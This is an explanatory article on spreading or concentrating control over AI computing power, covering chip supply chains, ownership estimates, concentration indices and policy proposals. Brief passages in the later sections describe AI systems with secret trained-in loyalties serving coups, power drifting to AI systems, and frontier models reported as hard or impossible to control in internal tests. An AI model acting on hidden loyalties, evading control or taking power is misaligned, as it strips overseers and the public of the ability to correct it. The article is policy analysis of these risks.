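# Distributed Compute Governance: Ways to Spread Control over AI Computing Power

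## What is AI compute, and what does it mean to control it?

Compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence, together with the chips and data centres that supply it. Training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and a small number of companies and countries own most of them. Compute governance means steering how people develop and use AI by applying rules, money or technology to compute. Examples include export bans on chips and grants of free computer time to universities. Distributed compute governance aims to spread control so that no single company or government decides who may build powerful AI. Proposals range from legal caps on how much compute one firm may hold to chips that cannot start a large job until several parties consent.

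### Chips, clusters and the cost of a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called parameters that a computer combines with an input to produce an output. Nearly all the work is multiplication and addition, and AI chips do huge numbers of these operations at the same time. Many of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for drawing images. Analysts usually compare AI chips with Nvidia's H100, using speed to convert other chips into "H100-equivalents".

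One chip is far too slow for a large model, so operators link thousands into a cluster, a set of chips connected closely enough to work on one job. Developers use clusters for training, in which software adjusts the model's parameters as the model works through vast amounts of text or other data, and for inference, in which the finished model answers questions or carries out tasks. "Frontier compute" is the amount and quality of compute needed to train or widely deploy the most capable models of the day.

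The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. For language models a short formula estimates the total for a training run:

C = 6ND

C is the number of FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words), with a token counted again each time the model goes over it. The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and the six is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Two of these happen as the token passes forward through the model, when each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The other four happen in the backward pass, which works out how to reduce the model's error. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, breaks these four down for a single layer into two operations to find how the error depends on the layer's input and two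 to find how it depends on the parameters themselves.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common for training, but chips are idle much of the time until data arrives, so this estimate assumes 40% of that rate. Ten thousand H100s then deliver 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and finish in 1.5 million seconds, or about 17 days. A thousand would need almost six months.

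The rule is an estimate, and it fits newer training methods less well. For models that send each token through only part of the network, N should include only the parameters used for that token. Developers also have models write practice answers and then learn from them. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) uses 6ND for the learning but adds two operations per parameter for every token the model generates, and for every token that a separate "teacher" model scores. Totals for the same model can therefore differ depending on what people count as training.

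Inference needs only the forward pass, so the example model uses 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token and matches its training compute after serving 30 trillion tokens. A popular model can reach that total. Inference took the larger share in older industry estimates collected in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), with 60% of Google's machine-learning energy in 2019–2021 and 90% of the workload at Amazon's cloud business. The balance can be very different at a frontier developer. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, according to share prospectus figures reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

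Because a single number can represent a whole training run, lawmakers can base rules on it. A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a legal duty or restriction applies. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The example run used about one-seventeenth of that amount. Training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve.

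### The supply chain, and who can refuse whom

An AI developer is at the end of a long chain of suppliers. Each supplier can, at least in principle, refuse to serve its customer.

| Step | Who does it | Whom they can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon | ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines behind the most advanced chips | Chip factories |
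| Fabrication | TSMC of Taiwan for most advanced AI chips | Chip designers |
| Chip design | Nvidia above all | Buyers of chips |
| Data centres, with their power and cooling | Hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) and smaller operators | Chip owners who need space |
| Cloud rental | Mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google outside China | AI developers and other tenants |
| Model development | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others | Users of the model |

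Sastry and colleagues put TSMC's share of contract manufacturing for the chips with smaller features at about 90%, and Nvidia's share of data-centre GPUs at over 90%, using figures from about 2020 to 2023. The Nvidia figure overstates how dependent buyers are on the company because it leaves out AI chips that are not GPUs. Anthropic, for example, spreads its work over Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from both Nvidia and AMD (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The lithography step has no such range of alternatives.

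How quickly a refusal to supply takes effect depends on where in the supply chain it happens. If ASML stopped selling to a chip factory, every chip already in a data centre would keep running, and the effect would appear only as the factory fell behind on new generations. A cloud owner can cut off a tenant the same day. Railway, which hosts other companies' software, had a major outage in 2026 and blamed Google Cloud for "incorrectly placing our account in a suspended status", as Hale (2026) reports in *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning*. A supplier that refuses a customer also loses a sale, so a firm with one or two very large customers will be reluctant to refuse them.

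Chip suppliers sometimes try to control what their customers do with the chips they buy. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* relays a claim that Nvidia told cloud providers to lease its GPUs only to customers it had approved. If the claim is right, Nvidia has a say over who uses its chips even after selling them.

Governments can intervene at any point in the supply chain. In October 2022 the United States banned the sale of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations and restricted the machines and software used to make them. In June 2026 it suddenly banned exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 models, which are at the far end of the chain. *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) describes foreign leaders' worry that Washington could cut off their projects at will.

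### The case for governing AI through its hardware

Most of this field builds on a framework from Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from universities, research institutes and OpenAI. They compare compute with the other inputs to AI development, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. A government could try to act on any of these. But data and algorithms cost almost nothing to copy, and nobody can withdraw them once they are public. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Skilled people have civil liberties that limit government control, and their talent is hard to measure. Chips are easier to regulate because they are physical objects.

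Compute is detectable. By the paper's power figures, the 10,000 H100s in the example would draw nearly 13 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it from the network, and two users cannot have the same hour of the same chip. It is quantifiable, since anyone with access can count the chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth. Finally, few firms make it, so rules that bind a handful of companies reach most of the world's supply. Of these four properties, detectability has the clearest gap. Satellites can find data centres, but most large ones hold ordinary servers, and satellite images cannot show which jobs are running inside.

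Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties support three capacities for governing AI. Visibility means knowing who is building and using advanced systems, for example through a register of chips or a duty on cloud companies to report very large customers. Allocation means changing who gets compute, as when a government buys computer time for academics. Enforcement means being able to stop a violation. Some enforcement tools would be built into the hardware, such as chips that can form fast links with only a limited number of others, which would make them poorly suited to a giant cluster. Sastry and colleagues describe these options as being at very different stages of readiness, and they disagree among themselves about which are desirable.

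The framework fits some dangers better than others. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by four of the nineteen authors, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which outperformed people at predicting protein structures after training on fewer than 10²³ operations, less than a sixtieth of the example run. A rule strict enough to catch a dangerous model of that size would also catch a great many harmless ones. Better algorithms also keep lowering the compute that any given ability requires. Heim and colleagues answer that as long as extra compute keeps improving models, the strongest will still come from the few developers with the largest clusters. This is a fair defence of governing the most capable models, but it applies much less to a specific dangerous ability that requires less compute every year.

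They also accept that control over compute can itself be dangerous if a regulator, government or company abuses it. Whoever holds a choke point can use it for good or bad purposes, so it matters exactly what a proposal to "spread control" would spread.

### Ownership, access and decision rights

Control over compute has three parts: who owns the chips (ownership), who may use them (access), and who must agree to a use or can stop it (decision rights).

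Suppose one company owns the 10,000 H100s and rents ten each to a thousand tenants. Access is then spread evenly among the tenants, but ownership and decision rights stay with the company, which can disconnect any or all of them whenever it likes, subject only to its contracts and the law. Ten chips are also too few for frontier training. Even if the model could fit on them, a tenant working alone would need about 48 years for the training run that the whole cluster finishes in 17 days. The tenants have frontier compute together only if they can pool the chips they rent and the owner lets them.

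The other parts of control can also change separately. The company might keep every chip but agree that no job may take more than half the cluster unless six of nine outside key holders approve. That would spread decision rights without changing ownership. Heim and colleagues describe a cryptographic "start switch" along these lines and compare it with the electronic locks on nuclear weapons. Or the company might sell each tenant its ten chips. Ownership would then be spread as widely as access, but if the chips needed a regular licence from their manufacturer to keep working, that one firm would still hold a veto over all thousand owners.

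Real contracts divide control less cleanly. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, which had bought the AI developer xAI that February, $1.25 billion a month for compute through May 2029. Either side could leave on 90 days' notice (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). SpaceX's chief, Elon Musk, said SpaceX had asked for the short commitment "as I thought we might need the compute back at some point" (Stocktwits, *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*). By October the agreements had grown to as much as $120.5 billion. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings and finds that neither side can give notice before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. Until then, SpaceX cannot take back the chips it owns without breaking its contract, so Anthropic holds part of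 the decision right.

After those dates, much depends on the market. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that in a shortage SpaceX could cancel, then offer Anthropic the same capacity at two or three times the price. Musk replied that either side could use the clause, and that SpaceX would earn less if compute became cheap and plentiful. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the exchange in *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). The contract does allow either side to cancel, but in a shortage the owner of the capacity can leave more easily. Cape Fear Advisors note that SpaceX had already told the US securities regulator it could easily find other customers for the capacity.

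Anthropic's older suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also hold stakes in it and compete with it, and Anthropic warns investors that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". To depend less on competitors, Forlini reports, Anthropic has a programme called Anthropic Direct, under which partners find the land and power and manage the data centres, while Anthropic still leases the compute, for $125.2 billion over five years.

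## Who owns and uses the world's AI compute today?

Companies rarely publish how many AI chips they own, so the most detailed public figures are estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The total was then about 20 million H100-equivalents.

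Google held about 5 million of these, or a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million came from the TPU chips it designs itself. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world total, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers. CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds" (newer firms whose main business is renting out AI chips), had about 850,000, or roughly 4%.

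### How Epoch AI counts chips

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold by dividing its reported revenue by average chip prices. Nvidia also tells investors that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. To divide that half among named companies, Epoch AI takes estimates from analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia, then checks them against each company's capital spending. This check led it to raise Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from 11% to about 13%. If the share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia's products would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in 2025, despite the AI building boom.

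The next step turns money into chips. Hyperscalers pay roughly 5–10% less for Nvidia servers than smaller clouds do, so they get more chips for each dollar. If they make up a fraction h of the market and receive a discount d, their chips per dollar exceed what the average price implies by a factor of

(1 − hd) / (1 − d)

With h at one half and d at 10%, this is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Epoch AI has more direct evidence for some owners. For example, CoreWeave publishes the power capacity of its data centres, and dividing that by the power needed for each chip and its supporting equipment gives a chip count.

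Most of the headline figures are medians from simulations that vary the uncertain inputs. For Google's TPUs, the estimates range from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. The simulations don't account for some other problems. Epoch AI counts chips when the maker delivers them, which can be months before they are running, and it credits some jointly owned sites to a single company. The H100-equivalent compares chips by their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic and ignores differences in memory and software. Those differences matter more for inference than for training. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while compute on the usual measure grew 2.6-fold.

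Epoch AI left the first quarter of 2026 out of the 71% calculation because that quarter's data were not final, and later evidence on ownership is mixed. All five hyperscalers accounted for slightly over half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026. Earlier in 2025, the four other than Meta had accounted for about half, so the group's share of Nvidia's sales fell. But growing shipments of Google's own chips, TPUs, should raise the hyperscalers' share of compute. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that quarterly TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, about half of all the TPU compute Google held at the end of 2025. Google will not own all of these TPUs, because Anthropic has begun buying them directly.

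### The developers who use the chips

Ownership figures are a poor guide to who trains the leading models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore separately estimates how much compute five frontier developers used for research, training and inference.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
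| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind are too close to rank with confidence. The range for SpaceXAI is narrow because most of its chips are in two well-studied data centres in Memphis. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are wide because outsiders do not know how the parent companies divide their chips.

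OpenAI leads this table but owns little compute. It rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic has rented mainly from Amazon and Google. Google and Meta own far more compute than their AI labs use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and that the other half must also run systems such as those that choose which content and ads people see. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that Meta used about half of its chips for such recommender systems.

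The line between one company's compute and another's is sometimes unclear. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own cloud customers. OpenAI receives part of the revenue but does not operate those chips, and the table leaves them out. Including them might add about 25% to OpenAI's total.

The five medians add up to 6.1 million. That is 31% of the 20 million chips sold, but the share of running chips was higher because some were still in boxes or on their way to a data centre. If chips take three months to enter use, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If the delay is six months, 12 million were running and the share is 51%. Epoch AI judged in May that the share was "probably" less than half. The rest goes to smaller language-model developers and to uses such as recommender systems, image and video generation, biology and robotics.

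Who uses compute can also change much faster than who owns it. Under its May 2026 deal with SpaceX, Anthropic rents all of the Colossus 1 data centre, which has roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The data centre's owner did not change, but the deal gave a competitor of SpaceXAI about half as much compute as SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025.

### A concentration index

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share:

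H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which gives large firms extra weight. A market with one firm scores 10,000, and a market with a hundred equal firms scores 100. Under the US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

For ownership of AI compute, Google's 25% share adds 625 to the index. The other four hyperscalers hold 46% between them, which adds at least 529, the figure if each holds an equal 11.5%. The index is therefore at least about 1,150. An uneven split, such as 20%, 12%, 9% and 5%, would raise it to 1,275. The owners of the remaining 29% add at most about 125 between them if none is larger than CoreWeave, which has a little over 4%. On these assumptions, the index is between 1,150 and 1,400, below the threshold.

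Chip design is far more concentrated than chip ownership. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of total AI compute, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data. That share alone adds at least 3,600 to the index. Google's TPUs make up almost 20% (nearly 4 million of 20 million) and add about 400. Amazon, AMD and Huawei account for most of the rest, which brings the total to at least 4,100. The index is higher still further up the supply chain. It is at least 8,100 for contract manufacturing of chips with smaller features, where TSMC has roughly 90% of the market, and 10,000 for extreme ultraviolet machines, where ASML has a monopoly. By this measure, ownership of data-centre chips is the least concentrated of the four steps.

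The answer also depends on how one defines the market. If the market is compute for frontier AI development, and the five developers in the table are its only users, their shares are about 28, 26, 19, 16 and 10%, and the index is about 2,200, well over the threshold. This figure overstates concentration because it leaves out other developers, including several in China. But the 1,150 figure probably understates it, because it pools chips that recommend videos with chips in frontier training clusters.

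The index misses some forms of power. Google designs chips, owns them, rents them out, trains its own models on them, and holds a stake in Anthropic, which is both its tenant and its competitor. The index doesn't capture this combination because it is calculated from shares at a single step of the supply chain. It also ignores cluster size. If a thousand firms each owned a thousandth of the world's chips, the index would fall to 10, yet none of them might have a cluster large enough for a frontier model. It ignores contracts too, including long leases that give a tenant part of the decision right. Finally, it counts the five hyperscalers as separate firms, although all are American companies subject to the same government.

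### Compute North, Compute South and Compute Desert

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) was the first systematic attempt to map AI compute by country. It used cloud companies' websites to list every "cloud region" of six large American and Chinese providers in October 2023. A cloud region is a group of linked data centres that customers can choose by location. The study recorded which Nvidia chips each region offered: the V100 (2017), the A100 (2020) or the H100, then the newest.

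They found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101 regions in 30 countries offered GPUs. China and the United States had 49 of the 101. Only the United States and the Netherlands had any H100s. From this the researchers drew three groups:

- "Compute North" is the United States, China and 15 other countries with A100s or H100s, chips suited to training. All of the 15 except India belong to the Global North.
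- "Compute South" is 13 countries that had only V100s, better suited to running finished models. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are examples.
- "Compute Desert" is everywhere else, with no AI chips from these providers. It includes most poor countries, but also Norway, Spain and the United Arab Emirates as they stood in 2023.

The grouping reflects how much legal power each country has over AI compute, because a government can most easily enforce its rules on equipment inside its borders. A Compute North country could require an audit before a model trains in a local data centre. A Compute South country has less influence over training but could still decide which models run on local chips. A poor country in the Compute Desert has neither option.

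A later census by the same Oxford researchers added three European providers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which have hardware for training. Brazil was the only South American country among the 33, and South Africa the only African one. The 2023 count had also included Argentina, Chile and Peru because they had V100s, so either the providers have retired those chips or the researchers no longer count them.

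One region may hold far more chips than another, which the researchers acknowledge is a serious weakness of counting regions. The 2023 census gave China more GPU regions than the United States, 27 to 22. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs and production records, puts 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. If countries are treated as firms, those two shares alone give a concentration index of almost 5,300. The census also left out Google's TPUs and government machines. It places Finland in the Compute Desert, although the country hosts LUMI, a publicly owned supercomputer with nearly 12,000 GPUs.

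The 10% for China is about twice the share that Chinese companies own in Epoch AI's ownership data, which is just over 5%. Smuggled chips, which the ownership figure excludes, probably explain much of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about 3% of the world total. Domestic production is unlikely to change China's position soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

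Even a large data centre on a country's own territory may belong to a foreign company. *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, separates three questions: how much compute is on a country's territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies make the chips. A country can do well on one and badly on the others. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment. The US government may therefore have legal authority over machines that another government considers its own. Countries that rent compute from abroad depend on the United States even more directly, since the World Bank estimates that the country supplies 87% of the world's cloud computing exports. Low-income countries buy almost none of those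 exports.

### Why so few companies own so much

Money is the most obvious reason. Microsoft's capital spending in 2025 was about $110 billion, Google's about $90 billion and Meta's $72 billion, though not all of it went on AI. Few other companies can spend that much, and it is becoming difficult even for these three. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that the five hyperscalers' combined capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

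An expensive cluster has to stay busy to pay for itself. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that this favours owners who can share a cluster among many customers or fill it with their own work. Google and Meta can fill theirs because their advertising businesses already need a great deal of AI compute. One expert they interviewed said that few customers do groundbreaking AI development, so cloud providers put their best chips in a few places to get "a critical mass of compute in some location". Developers elsewhere could send their training jobs to the United States with little loss of speed, and the early American lead persisted.

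Electricity limits who can use the chips they have bought. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave then had 79,000 GPUs waiting for power. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, those GPUs cost more than $2 billion and were earning nothing, a delay that a small firm could hardly afford.

Besides paying lower prices, large buyers may get new chips first, though some neoclouds also get early access. Nvidia invests in neoclouds and supports them in other ways to keep a few powerful customers from dominating its market.

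Google has a further advantage in its in-house chips, which cost it perhaps half as much as Nvidia's for the same nominal speed. In 2025 it spent $12–13 billion on about 2 million TPUs, or a little over $6,000 each. Its TPUs total almost 4 million H100-equivalents, mostly from about 2 million chips in each of two years, which implies that an average TPU was worth about one H100. Nvidia's Blackwell chips cost $30,000 to $40,000 and are worth about 2.5 H100s, or $12,000 to $16,000 per H100-equivalent. This rough comparison leaves out what Google spends on designing TPUs, but Google can spread that cost over millions of chips, while most companies don't need enough chips to do the same.

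### Will concentration rise?

Epoch AI argues that OpenAI and Anthropic are likely to take a growing share of the world's compute. It estimates that the two together used 15–20% of the running total at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If the pair start at 20% and keep up that difference, their share after t years is

20% × (4/3)ᵗ

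This calculation gives 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. Epoch AI calls it a "naïve illustration", and two years of growth at one company is weak evidence for a trend.

In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You finds that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure reached almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending grows about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, also by Josh You, finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year over the same period. Spending growth does not directly measure growth in computing power because prices change. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, but the hourly price of renting a GPU also rose by about 30% in early 2026, so the two effects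 may roughly cancel for companies that rent.

This growth affects everyone else through higher rental prices. Much of the world's compute is committed under long-term contracts, so a developer that wants more quickly has to outbid other users or take over their capacity. University groups and small firms then pay more for the same chips, even if nobody has refused them access.

Once the two companies use most of the world's AI compute, their compute use can grow no faster than total production. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth from that point would require spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year. This spending is already close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and Epoch AI thinks it could keep doubling only if AI itself greatly speeds up economic growth. The frontier developers will therefore slow down within a few years,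 come to dominate the industry, or both.

Ownership could become less concentrated in the meantime. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUs in late 2025 and early 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to own 10–20% of the TPUs made in 2026 if production meets forecasts. Nvidia earned 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue from "sovereign AI", a loose marketing term for projects meant to give countries outside the United States their own capacity. If both trends continue, the ownership index could fall while two developers use a growing share of the world's compute.

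## Is it safer to spread control of compute or to keep it in few hands?

People who worry about powerful AI disagree about whether concentrated compute is a danger or a safeguard. Some expect that whoever holds most of it will stop needing other people's consent. Others expect that if thousands of people hold it, no government will be able to prevent one of them from causing a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, treats the centralisation of power, competition between developers and dangerous capabilities as separate risks. A policy that lowers one can easily raise another.

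### The case for spreading

The argument that concentrated compute threatens everyone else has four steps:

1. Compute buys AI labour, because more chips can run more copies of a capable model.
2. AI labour can replace the workers, officials and soldiers whose cooperation rulers and firms now need.
3. People's ability to withhold that cooperation is one of the main checks on power.
4. So whoever holds most of the compute can escape that check, unless something else takes its place.

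The amount of labour that compute can supply is mostly a matter of arithmetic. An H100 running at a tenth of its top speed could serve the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier training example at about 500 tokens a second, enough for ten AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) writing 50 tokens a second each. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which could have run some 17 million agents continuously if the company had used them for nothing else. The total depends heavily on the assumed speeds, but it is proportional to the number of chips, so an owner with a tenth of the compute can run a tenth as many copies of the same model.

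Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that people can check their leaders' power by bargaining, because leaders cannot have an economy or an army without them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues add in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this dependence may restrain states more than elections do. States extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. Pay for work has made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to look after its citizens.

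Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply similar reasoning to sudden seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who plan a coup need soldiers and officials to go along with it, and some refuse. AI systems in the same jobs might obey one leader without question, or have secret loyalties trained into them. A small group might also have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. Of these three risks, exclusive access depends most directly on who controls compute. Spreading chips among more owners does little about secret loyalties, since ten owners can all run copies of the same compromised model.

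The weakest part of the argument is the claim that whoever holds the compute can escape all checks. A company with 17 million agents still needs electricity, replacement chips and a building that the police do not enter. AI can replace office staff well before robots can replace soldiers, so the danger is greatest when the holder is a government or a company with government support.

Kulveit and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that spreading chips would be enough. Firms that keep people in charge of decisions may lose business to firms that hand the decisions to AI, so power could pass to AI systems themselves instead of to a small group of people. This pressure exists whether chips have five owners or a thousand, and more owners might even make the competition fiercer.

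Drago and Laine want AI spread as widely as possible, with cheap local compute and eventually "a GPU in every home". But they also want protection against catastrophes, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for new diseases and rewriting insecure old software. They expect that after a large AI disaster, governments would centralise the technology and not give the power back. The Intelligence Curse also accepts some limits on access to AI, particularly for totalitarian states.

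Drago and Laine's plan depends on a period of years in which people working with AI outperform AI alone, so that many people can gain a share of the AI economy. In 2025 they cited a trend that put models almost seven years away from completing month-long tasks with 80% success. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 12-hour tasks half the time and that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, in 21 months they would complete month-long tasks (about 167 working hours) half the time. Even if the tasks they can complete with 80% success are an eighth as long, three more doublings would add only 16 or 17 months. On that trend, models would reach the 80% standard in about three years instead of almost seven.

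### Models that only their makers can use

Recent reports suggest that AI companies already have exclusive access to models stronger than those they release. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who said in November that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covered an Anthropic report on one such model. The company used Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agent work and producing data, and had no plans to release it. Model 2 was a smaller improvement than the company's previous major one, so the advantage may have been modest.

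Customers who rent compute or buy a subscription get only the models a developer chooses to sell, while the developer can use its best model to build the next one, even if it withholds that model from customers. It may have a good reason to withhold it. Mills reports that researchers had found the strongest models difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. If a developer withholds a model that is very good at hacking, fewer people can misuse it, but the few who keep it gain a larger advantage. Withheld models can also still cause accidents. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and she attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models.

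### The case for few hands

Each additional holder of powerful AI may be malicious or careless, or may fail to prevent its theft. In October 2026, research listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. A small group could afford each attack.

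More holders also make it harder for everyone to slow down. A developer that pauses alone may lose its place to a competitor. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, Fortune (2026) reports. An agreement between two developers has one relationship to monitor, but five developers have ten pairs that might distrust each other, and fifty have 1,225.

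A single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work, would not necessarily end the race, because rival countries might speed up in response. Hadshar and Davidson examine this problem in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They also doubt that one project would be much more secure. It would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it might provoke larger attacks earlier. They conclude that the overall effect of centralising is "very unclear", but tentatively guess that it would be bad because it would concentrate power.

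The most detailed argument for keeping chips together concerns a government's ability to stop AI development. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines what governments would need in order to halt development later, if they decided the danger had become unacceptable. It does not call for a halt today. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley.

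He proposes an international ban on training runs above a compute threshold. States would move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and inspect one another. People could keep using existing models if these were not catastrophically dangerous.

The ban applies to training because a dangerous model is harder to control once it exists. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. No one knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy has been deleted. A government that waited until after training would have to monitor even very small clusters.

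Spread-out chips undermine the ban because a government could track 99% of the world's compute and still miss enough for a large secret training run. The world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 1% of that is 200,000, twice Barnett's upper figure for training a frontier model. Those chips would once have had to be in one place, but better methods for training across distant sites weaken that requirement.

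Better algorithms make the problem worse every year. Barnett collects estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today, it would take about 120 chips after four years at the slow rate, or about three chips after two years at the fast rate. Barnett accepts that preventing this would require limits on research as well as chips, and that these limits would be hard to enforce.

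Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, and chips are hard to collect once they have spread. Barnett therefore recommends that governments act early by limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent compute in the cloud instead. Small users would keep their access to compute, while the chips stayed in a few large data centres that governments could find.

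### Who would gain from a limit on small buyers

Barnett's rule would spread access while concentrating ownership and decision rights. A university or start-up that would have bought 64 chips would have to rent computing power instead, from a provider that could raise the price or suspend its account. Hyperscalers and the larger neoclouds would gain customers who had no other choice. The United States would also gain, because it has most of the world's AI compute. Its export ban on Anthropic's Fable 5 models has already given foreign users a reason to fear that kind of dependence.

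Barnett's argument has some internal tension. He sees the growing influence of AI companies as one threat to restraint, because he expects them to lobby against it. Yet the sales limit would bring more business to the big cloud owners, which profit from continued AI development. His proposed reporting duties would show governments more of what developers are doing, but would not restrict what a cloud owner may charge or whom it may refuse.

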